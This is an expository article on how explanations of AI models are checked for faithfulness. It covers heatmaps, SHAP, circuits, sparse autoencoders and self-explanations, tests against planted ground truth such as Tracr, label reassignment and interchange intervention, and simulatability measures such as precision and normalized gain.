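# Checking explanations of AI models against known ground truth

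## What counts as an explanation of a model, and what counts as checking it

An explanation of an AI model is any statement, map or diagram offered as the reason the model produced an output. Neural networks need explaining because nobody writes their rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, but it doesn't produce a description of which regularities the network learned from them. Researchers have built many tools that produce such descriptions, but checking whether a description is true is harder than producing one.

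*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) begins with an imagined network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. Many more of the centre's images show cancer, and the centre also prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of each one. The network can therefore score well by detecting the timestamp and ignoring the tissue. Researchers call the timestamp a spurious feature because it correlates with the label but has nothing to do with the real task. To find out what the network relies on, a developer might draw a heatmap, which colours the X-ray most strongly on the pixels that contributed most to the output. The developer would take colour on the corner to mean that the network relies on the timestamp, and colour on the tumour to mean that it works as intended. Either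 conclusion holds only if the heatmap is correct, which the developer can't tell from the heatmap itself.

The case is invented but realistic. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a network that could recognise the hospital could use it to help predict the diagnosis. A network trained to recognise the hospital did so almost without error. Heatmaps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but the researchers had drawn the maps so that only the most influential regions stood out. On a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 subregions were each enough to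 identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A reader who relied on the heatmap might have masked the token and wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

People use heatmaps of this kind in practice. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) cites them, alongside artificially generated images, as evidence that COVID-19 classifiers relied on parts of the X-ray outside the lungs. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the usual safeguard for medical classifiers, which is to give doctors a heatmap with every prediction. Doctors are supposed to spot the cases where the classifier used the wrong part of the image, but the paper calls the evidence that they do so thin.

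### The main kinds of explanation

The X-ray heatmap is a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a field in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. The oldest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model around a single prediction. It samples inputs near the one in question, records the original model's outputs on them and fits a linear formula with few terms (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019). Features with large coefficients count as important. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treats the features as players in a cooperative game. Each player's score is its average contribution over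 all the orders in which the players could join, and the scores add up to a fixed total such as the model's prediction (*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022).

Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline input $x'$, for instance a black image, and adds up gradients along the straight line from there to the real input $x$. For a model $F$, the score of feature $i$ is

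$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

These methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly, because they measure different quantities. For example, suppose a toy classifier outputs 1 if an image contains a timestamp, a tumour or both. If $t$ and $u$ are 1 when the timestamp and the tumour are present and 0 otherwise, then $F = t + u - tu$. For an image that has both, the gradient for the timestamp is $1 - u = 0$, and the gradient for the tumour is also 0, so neither matters on this measure. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with a blank image as baseline, give each of them one half. Zhou and colleagues argue that attribution methods compute mathematical properties of the model's decision function, and that calling such a property "importance" needs justification.

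An attribution covers a model's input and output but not what happens in between, which a *circuit* is meant to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a circuit as a set of components in the network's graph of computations, along with the connections between them, that jointly contribute to a behaviour. In the best-known example, two attention heads (components that carry information from one word position to another) together let a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

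*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) deal with a different obstacle. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active neurons hard to read. An SAE is a second network that takes the first network's internal activity $h$ and rewrites it as a combination of a few features $z$ from a large dictionary $D$. Its training keeps two quantities small at once, the error of the reconstruction and the total activity of the features:

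$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

A person or another language model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. An explanation built this way contains two claims: that the label fits the feature, and that the feature played a part in the output. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature can have a coherent label and still do nothing in the computation that follows. Other tools translate internal activity directly into words, without using the dictionary. LatentQA, for example, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations.

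Finally, a *self-explanation* is a language model's own account of why it answered as it did, written before the answer (a chain of thought) or after it (post hoc). Anyone can get one by asking another question in a chat window, without access to the model's weights. The model may be able to draw on information about its own processing that outsiders cannot easily recover, but because it was trained on human writing, it may instead give the reasons a human would give.

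### Faithful, or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that many authors had conflated. *Faithfulness*, which some authors call "correctness" or "fidelity", is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. As an example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness, they describe a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and then used to explain another component's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because of that training, but nothing ties them to how the decisions were made. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached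 reasons for the model's own.

An expert's approval of an explanation doesn't show that it describes the model correctly, because a model and a person can reach the same answer in different ways, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Suppose the X-ray classifier relies on the timestamp in the corner of the image, and a radiologist judges heatmaps by whether they cover the tumour. A broken attribution method that highlights the densest mass in every image will highlight the tumour. The radiologist will rank it above a working method, which will highlight the timestamp.

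Judging explanations by taste can lead to the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues mention SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient method promoted for maps that are less noisy and easier to read, although nobody had established that a faithful map should be smooth.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or on human-written "correct" explanations. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model, and so would not need the explanation. Human-written explanations describe what the model should have done, which is of little help when the prediction is wrong. The conclusion seems right for ordinary trained networks but slightly too strong as a universal rule. A person who has built a model around a rule they chose knows the right explanation, and much of the experimental work on explanations depends on this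 exception.

Plausible self-explanations are especially easy to mistake for faithful ones, because language models are best at writing fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on self-explanations has overemphasised plausibility, and suggests that one cause may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Raters can reward a reason for sounding sensible, but they can't see whether it was the model's actual reason.

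Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and critics can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep producing such counterexamples and call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or on a given region of inputs. For example, a heatmap method might work well when a model relies on a stamp in a corner but be useless when it relies on a difference in contrast across the whole image.

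### Why the right explanation is normally unknown

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the timestamp doesn't need a heatmap and can just compare the model's outputs on the same X-rays with and without the stamp. But as Zhou and colleagues say, for almost any real dataset nobody can list the possible artefacts in advance. Zech and colleagues' networks, for example, could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with perfect accuracy. The researchers had to go through the images by hand before they noticed that the emergency department's scans were stored in the archive with inverted colours. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

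Attribution maps are meant to reveal when a network relies on unexpected features. But scoring a map requires knowing which features the network actually uses, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the map. Every other kind of explanation has the same problem.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the decision process as not directly observable. This is a fair description even though every weight and intermediate number is open to inspection, because nobody would state a reason at that level, and translating the numbers into higher-level terms involves choices. Barez and colleagues give a case where careful researchers chose differently. Several teams studied small networks that had learned group operations, the "multiplication tables" of abstract algebra. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks used one algorithm, Stander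 and colleagues argued for another in 2024, and Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete in 2025 and offered a framework that covers both. The accounts differed even though the models were tiny and the reverse engineering was serious. The survey leaves open whether an explanation of a network's mechanism has an objective ground truth at all, since the same circuit can be described at more than one level of abstraction.

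### Three substitutes for the missing answer

Researchers can't know the right explanation of an ordinary model, so they check explanations against something they can know. They have three main ways of doing this. The choice between them isn't purely technical, because each reflects a different idea of what an explanation is for.

If an explanation describes what goes on in a model, then a fair test of it needs a model whose workings are already known. Researchers make one by building in a rule, circuit or feature, or by altering the training data so that, for example, the model can reach high accuracy only by using the timestamp. They then run the explanation tool and check whether its output matches the mechanism they planted. The score measures how well the tool works on models built that way. Using it to judge the tool on models without a planted mechanism assumes that the result carries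 over.

**Measured behaviour on changed inputs.** An explanation can also be used to predict a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a heatmap amounts to a claim about which parts of the input matter, so erasing the high-scoring parts should change the output and erasing the low-scoring parts should not. For an explanation in words, an observer (a person or a program) can read it, predict the model's output on an edited input, and compare the prediction with what the model does. These tests don't require a specially built model, but the edits must be chosen carefully. In the toy classifier above, erasing either the timestamp or the tumour leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, so a test that removes one feature at a time would make both features look useless.

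Researchers also disagree about what such tests measure. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that a test of a self-explanation that looks only at outputs can show whether the model's words and behaviour are consistent, but not what process produced them. This is a serious objection for someone who wants to know the mechanism, though it may not matter for predicting what the model will do next.

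**Human performance.** If explanations are meant to help people, the obvious test is to give them to one group but not another and compare how well each group predicts the model, catches its errors or makes the final decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification of evaluations, which runs from domain experts on real tasks, through simplified versions of those tasks, to computed scores that involve no people. Most tests in the field use computed scores because user studies are slow and expensive. Baer and colleagues point out that these tests assume that how accurately an explanation reflects the model makes a difference to the person reading it. An error may make no difference if it is in a part of a heatmap that nobody looks at.

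An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust those answers, and perform better than they would without the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance cannot test faithfulness, and they are surely right. But a hospital would still have good reason to use the system if its only concern were to stop wrong diagnoses from reaching patients.

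## The view that an explanation must match the model's mechanism

The statement that a network called an X-ray cancerous because of its timestamp is a causal claim. It means that the timestamp changed something inside the network and that this change produced the output. On the strictest view, an explanation that names the wrong causes has failed, even if it is useful in other ways. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that testing such a claim requires a stable component to point to, a prediction of what changing that component will do, and a clear standard for success or failure. The paper argues that many current accounts of networks' inner workings do not meet these requirements.

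An explanation should identify the cause of a model's behaviour because different causes can produce the same behaviour, and the right repair depends on the cause. Suppose a timestamp appears on exactly the cancerous images in an archive, and one network detects the timestamp while another detects the tumour. Both networks give the same answer on every archived image, and their answers differ only when the cancer centre stops printing timestamps. To prevent the resulting errors, a developer has to know which network the hospital is using.

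If explanations are causal claims, it makes sense to test explanation methods first on networks whose causal mechanisms are known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare current research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue that because attribution methods are usually claimed to work on any network of some broad class, a single failure within that class refutes the claim. A pass proves much less, because the method may still fail on another network. But anyone who still wants to rely on a method after it fails has to explain why it should do better on a harder case.

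### Planting a cause in the data

The simplest way to get a known cause is to edit a dataset. Zhou and colleagues use the example of adding a watermark to X-rays that have none. They first change labels at random, so that each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. Then they add the watermark according to the new label, for example to every image now labeled positive. If they kept the original labels and marked every cancer image, a network could still rely on the tissue instead of the watermark.

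A network that ignores the mark can now have an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, while one that reads the mark can still score 100%. If $r$ is 0.8, a network that always diagnoses the tissue correctly matches 80% of the new labels. If $r$ is 0.2, it can reach 80% by giving the opposite of each diagnosis. At $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random and the tissue carries no information about them, so the limit is 50%.

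On a finite test set, a network that ignores the mark might beat the cap by luck. If the cap is $p^*$ and there are $N$ test images, the chance of reaching accuracy $p$ or better is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

Take $r = 0.5$, 200 test images and an accuracy of 95%. The network has to get at least 190 coin tosses right, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\,2^{-200}\approx 1.5\times 10^{-44}.$$

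So the network used the mark. At $r = 0.8$, a network that ignored the mark would still have only about a one in a billion chance of the same score, but this shows only that the mark contributed something. The tissue may have contributed too, and we can't tell how much of the attribution each should get. The test is therefore cleanest at $r = 0.5$. Even there, other pixels could affect the output of a network with 95% accuracy on a few images, but Zhou and colleagues consider this effect too small to matter.

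It remains to decide where a correct heatmap should put its colour. The obvious answer is "on the mark", but this is wrong for images that have no mark. A network can call an X-ray negative because the corner is empty, and a map that colours the empty corner is then correct. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a watermark on the top edge of positive images and on the bottom edge of negative ones. A network might look only at the top edge and answer "negative" whenever it finds nothing there. Anyone who scored the negative images by the bottom mark alone would reject an accurate map. The region to be highlighted is therefore the union of the pixels that any of the marks would have changed, which they call the joint effective region:

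$$\phi_\cup(x)=\bigcup_l \phi_l(x),$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels that mark $l$ alters in image $x$. The standard is lenient, since a map may colour any part of the union, but none of the five heatmap methods they tried met it consistently.

### Building the cause into the network

With an edited dataset, researchers know which part of the input causes the network's output, but not how the network uses that part. To test a claim about a circuit, they need a network whose internal workings they also know.

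Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, produces a model with a known mechanism by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each position in a text and passes it through layers that read the vector and add to it. Some layers consist of attention heads, which link the positions, and others work on each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer.

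One of the example programs computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx" it first marks the x's (1, 0, 0, 1) and then averages the marks up to each position (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2). Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each operation can return.
3. It turns each operation into a piece of network: here, a position-by-position layer for the marking and an attention head for the averaging.
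4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that none runs before its inputs are ready.
5. It joins the pieces, giving each variable dimensions of the vector that no other variable uses.
6. It writes out the weights.

The resulting vector has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer, so a researcher can check a proposed circuit against the program piece by piece.

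Networks built like this differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of their weights and activations are zero and that their features never share dimensions, whereas features in trained networks are thought to do so. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make the networks more natural by training them to compress the vector into fewer dimensions. One compressed network still sorted numbers almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would be a match. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the program had a separate dimension for every possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly and could not serve as ground truth for it.

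Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, go the other way and train an ordinary network to follow a chosen program. The method, interchange intervention training, works by swapping internal activity between inputs. A researcher picks a variable $V$ in the program and assigns it a group of neurons $\Pi(V)$. The program then runs on a base input $b$, except that $V$ takes the value it would have on a different input, the source $s$. The network goes through the same swap with the assigned neurons, and training pushes its output towards the program's. If $\mathrm{Swap}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of $M$ after such a swap, $C$ is the program and $N_\theta$ the network, the quantity to minimise is

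$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{Swap}(C,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{Swap}(N_\theta,b,s,\Pi(V))\big).$$

When it reaches zero, every such swap has the same effect in the network as in the program, and the program counts as a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Their smallest example shows why correct answers alone don't establish this. A network with two hidden units computes logical AND, which is true only if both inputs are true. Each unit is meant to represent one input, and the network returns "true" if the two units add up to more than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. But the first unit has the value 0.45 on (true, false), and the second has the value 0.5 on (false, true). If a researcher combines these two values, both variables in the program are true and the program returns "true", while the units add up to only 0.95 and the network returns "false". This happens because each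 unit's value also depends slightly on the other input. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one swap raises it to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers.

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the method never swaps activity in the neurons that have no counterpart in the program. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and one component of the network does all of this correctly. Two spare components could still carry $x$ and $-x$, which cancel out until somebody changes one of them. The strict version of the training therefore swaps activity in a spare component too, and penalizes the network if the output moves away from the correct answer for the base input. Each round trains the network to match the program when the assigned components change, to keep its output the same when the spare components change, and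 to give the right answer when nothing changes. The researchers built 86 small transformers with known circuits, and trained the 16 main ones until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data.

Even this ground truth depends on how researchers intervene on the model. The strict penalty makes a spare component's influence constant across the task's inputs, but a constant influence can still affect the output. In one of the 16 main models, swapping activity in the median spare component changed none of the outputs, while setting its activity to zero changed 75% of them. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers distrust the zeroing test.

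Larger language models need a method that takes less work, which is to fine-tune a rule into them. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) describe each case by ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and draw a random decision tree that uses one to four of them. They then train a language model with two billion parameters on 100,000 examples of the tree's yes-or-no decisions, worded in about 1,000 different ways, and keep the model if it agrees with the tree on more than 95% of validation cases. They put the rule in the weights because a tool could simply read a rule in the prompt. They then know which fields and thresholds decide the answer, but they don't claim that the model contains a tree-like structure. The method can therefore test claims about what the model relies on, but not claims about its circuits.

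### Whether the network used what the researchers planted

High accuracy on a doctored dataset doesn't prove that the network used the doctored feature. Zhou and colleagues make this complaint about two earlier benchmarks, and the case is clearer against one than the other.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used images with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. It treated a heatmap that put all its weight on the background as ideal. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images scores highly when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal. These scores don't show which of the two the network uses when it sees both, so a heatmap that highlights the dog may be right. Cutting out the animal doesn't settle this either, because a dog-shaped hole in the bamboo still shows that there was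 a dog.

Yang and Kim (2019) were more careful in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects onto scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the second's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Objects clearly mattered more to the first network than to the second, and the benchmark required only that difference.

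The dispute is about a finer test, in which a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. Yang and Kim expected the dog to influence a network trained to name scenes, but, as Zhou and colleagues object, the bamboo is enough to identify the scene. Yang and Kim had already tested the network on bamboo forests without the dog, and its accuracy dropped from 97% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues reply that the network was never trained on bamboo forests without a dog, so the drop may only reflect unfamiliar images. The accuracy figures aren't enough to settle this. But the network still recognised most of the forests without the dog, so it would be hard to call a map wrong for giving most of its weight to the bamboo.

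Label reassignment was designed to end this kind of argument, and it does so by making the alternatives useless. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless extend the objection to every trained network, including those of Zhou and colleagues. In their own demonstration, a network reached 100% training accuracy on images with relevant objects at the centre and at the edge, and it had learned to use only the ones at the edge. They conclude that researchers have to set the weights by hand. They show how to do so for a network that names the most common colour in an image. For a whole-number colour value $x$, and with ReLU standing for the operation that replaces negative numbers by zero, they define

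$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),$$
$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

The first expression is 1 when $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, together recognise a colour, and later layers count the pixels of that colour. Every pixel of a relevant colour affects the output by the same amount.

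The objection is only partly right about label reassignment. A network may read one digit of a timestamp and ignore the rest, so a correct map need not cover the whole stamp. But nothing outside the stamp can account for the score, so a map that highlights anything there is still wrong. For images, Zhou and colleagues measure the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the region, which assumes only that nothing outside the region can account for the score. Setting the weights by hand answers the rest of the objection, but the resulting network resembles trained ones even less, as Zhang and colleagues concede.

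### Whether planted mechanisms are too simple

Hardly anyone claims that planted mechanisms are like learned ones. Lindner and colleagues call a test on compiled networks a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues, whose networks each run one small algorithm, say that a method that can't find the circuit there won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Zhong and colleagues similarly defend their decision trees by arguing that tools that do poorly in a simple and favourable setting are unlikely to work in a real audit.

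This reply holds only if planted cases are easier in every respect that matters, and they aren't always. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfection, and suggested that this is why some gradient-based tools did badly. A tool that fails for that reason might do well on an ordinary network.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give more evidence of this kind in *How to train your model organism*, which examines the side effects of training a language model to show a chosen behaviour. Models trained this way for research are called model organisms. In a sample of 80 of the models from *Pando*, the quality of ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, which restored much of what the models had lost. They then tested the logit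 lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate activity as if it were about to become output words. The tool's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 model organisms from another collection, its success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that damage to the models caused some of the tool's failures. Planting a behaviour can also make a test too easy, because narrow training sometimes leaves traces in a model's activity that reveal the behaviour.

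A tool's failure on a model with a planted rule counts against the tool only if the planting didn't cause the failure. Researchers can check this by comparing the altered model with the original, as Wang and colleagues do, or by planting the same rule in several ways. They can also keep the test close to the case they care about. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers, before examining the real network, train others that must rely on a known feature and see whether the planned tool finds it. A hospital could do this by adding artificial stamps to its own X-rays. If the tool missed the stamps, the hospital would have a good reason not to use it, though finding them would be little evidence that the tool could detect artefacts of a quite different kind.

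### When several explanations fit

The deepest objection is that there may be no single mechanism to match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found about 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to swaps exactly as each algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fitted the network, in 159 ways altogether. Interchange intervention training aims for this same standard, so a perfect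 score on it shows that a network implements the chosen program but doesn't rule out another.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The problem shrank when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because less of the network was idle. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who claims this should show why.

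Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for something similar in three pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. The questions took two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from Simba to the villain Scar. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This often changed the model's preference from the final answer ("Scar") to the first step's answer ("Simba"). Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

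Yavuz's finding may just be redundancy, as in the toy classifier that answers 1 for a timestamp, a tumour or both. A full explanation would then name both groups of neurons, and an explanation would be false only if it presented one of them as indispensable. The XOR networks are a greater threat to the mechanism view because the competing explanations describe different algorithms and can't simply be combined. This matters in practice because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. Researchers' own choices make the problem worse. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits and concluded that the evidence for a circuit doesn't hold up when those choices change.

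Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, this criterion could not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to dismiss a quite different one because it has one more component. They have more hope for stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's activity and any omission must be justified. The strict training of Gupta and colleagues enforces something like this from the start by penalising any influence from components outside the chosen circuit. But their networks therefore contain less of the redundancy that makes ordinary networks ambiguous, so a good score on them can't show that a tool can handle that redundancy.

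A weaker version of the demand survives. Even where many explanations fit a model, many others don't, and a planted mechanism can expose them. If the labels are random and only the timestamp predicts them, an explanation that credits the tumour is wrong on any reading. Whether scientists can demand more than this is an old question. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but yield the same predictions. They also suggest that one could give up on finding a single true explanation and accept any that lets its user predict or control the model.

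## The view that an explanation must predict the model's behaviour

Méloux and colleagues treat prediction as a fallback for when no single mechanism explains a network, but other researchers start from it. If a classifier called an X-ray cancerous because of the timestamp, anyone who has read that explanation should expect the answer to change often once the stamp is erased. A reader who gains no such expectations from an explanation has learned very little about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether reading it makes people better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions.

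Anyone who can run the model can apply this standard, which is its main attraction. To check a prediction, a researcher runs the model on a second input and compares the output with the prediction. The researcher doesn't have to plant a mechanism in the model, read the weights or decide which of several algorithms the network uses, so the test works on ordinary commercial models. LIME applies the same standard when it fits its formula to the model's outputs on nearby inputs.

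Mayne and colleagues add that the test keeps working as models improve. Many earlier tests of self-explanations plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions following it, but newer models follow fewer of these hints. Their test instead relies on models changing their answers when the relevant facts change, which any competent model will still do.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

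Simulatability is how well an observer, human or program, can predict a model's outputs. A 2020 study by Hase and Bansal measured it in human observers in two ways. In *forward simulation*, the observer studies some inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicts the outputs on new inputs. For example, a radiologist might look at twenty X-rays with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predict its answers on twenty more without heatmaps. In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer sees one input, the model's output and perhaps an explanation, then predicts the output on an edited version of that input. The radiologist might see one X-ray with the classifier's answer and a heatmap, then predict the answer after a stamp is removed from the image.

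Neither test should show the observer an explanation of the output they have to predict. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that such an explanation may contain the answer. Anyone who reads "the mass is clearly malignant" can tell what the classifier answered, whether or not the mass influenced that answer.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered no. The explanation was coherent and its background facts were correct, yet it gave readers a false idea of how the model would behave.

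To score such explanations, Chen and colleagues have language models write a set of related questions. A reader then infers from the explanation $e$ what the model will answer to each question $x'$. Call this inference $h_e(x')$ and the model's real answer $o_{x'}$. Sometimes the explanation gives no basis for an inference, and those questions drop out, which leaves a set $C^*$. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader is right:

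$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x')=o_{x'}\big].$$

*Generality* measures how varied those questions are. If $\alpha$ is a measure of similarity, such as the share of words that two questions have in common, then

$$\mathrm{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'').$$

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. The test questions ask whether sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly, and whether pigs can swim. From the explanation, the reader infers that the model will answer "yes" for the three birds, but can infer nothing about its answer for pigs. If the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, the precision is 1/3. If it wrongly answers "yes" for all three, the precision is 1, even though the explanation is false about birds. That score is appropriate because the explanation is supposed to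 describe the model.

If generality were not also measured, an explanation could score well on precision while covering almost nothing. "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to a narrower range of questions than "humans do not consume meat". Chen and colleagues found practically no correlation between precision and generality, so neither can be used as a proxy for the other.

Readers don't always draw the same inference, however. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators inferred that the model would also compare lifespans to decide whether turtles outlive sharks, while others thought they could infer nothing about that question. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer only what the explanation entails, using common sense to fill the gaps. Agreement was still only moderate on one dataset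 and fair on the other. But the measure could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected.

### What the explanation adds

A precision of 80% sounds good until one learns that observers score 80% without the explanation. The usual remedy is to have the observer predict twice. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write the two predictions as

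$$\hat y^{(1)}=P(x,y,x_{\mathrm{cf}}),\qquad \hat y^{(2)}=P(x,y,e,x_{\mathrm{cf}}),$$

where $P$ is the observer, $x$ the original input, $y$ the model's answer, $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$ the edited input and $e$ the explanation. Only the explanation differs between them. *Simulatability gain* is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result *normalized simulatability gain*:

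$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points and the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, which means the observer makes 30% fewer errors. A rise from 50% to 56% is also a gain of 6 points, but the normalized gain is only 0.12. A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it misled the observer.

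The normalized score becomes unstable when prediction is already easy. With 100 test questions and a baseline of 98%, one more correct guess moves the score from 0 to 0.5. A score of 1 may also be impossible, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score for two open-weight language models by imagining an observer who always knew the model's most common answer. The limit was 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.78 for Qwen3-32B.

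### Testing explanations of behaviour that nobody planted

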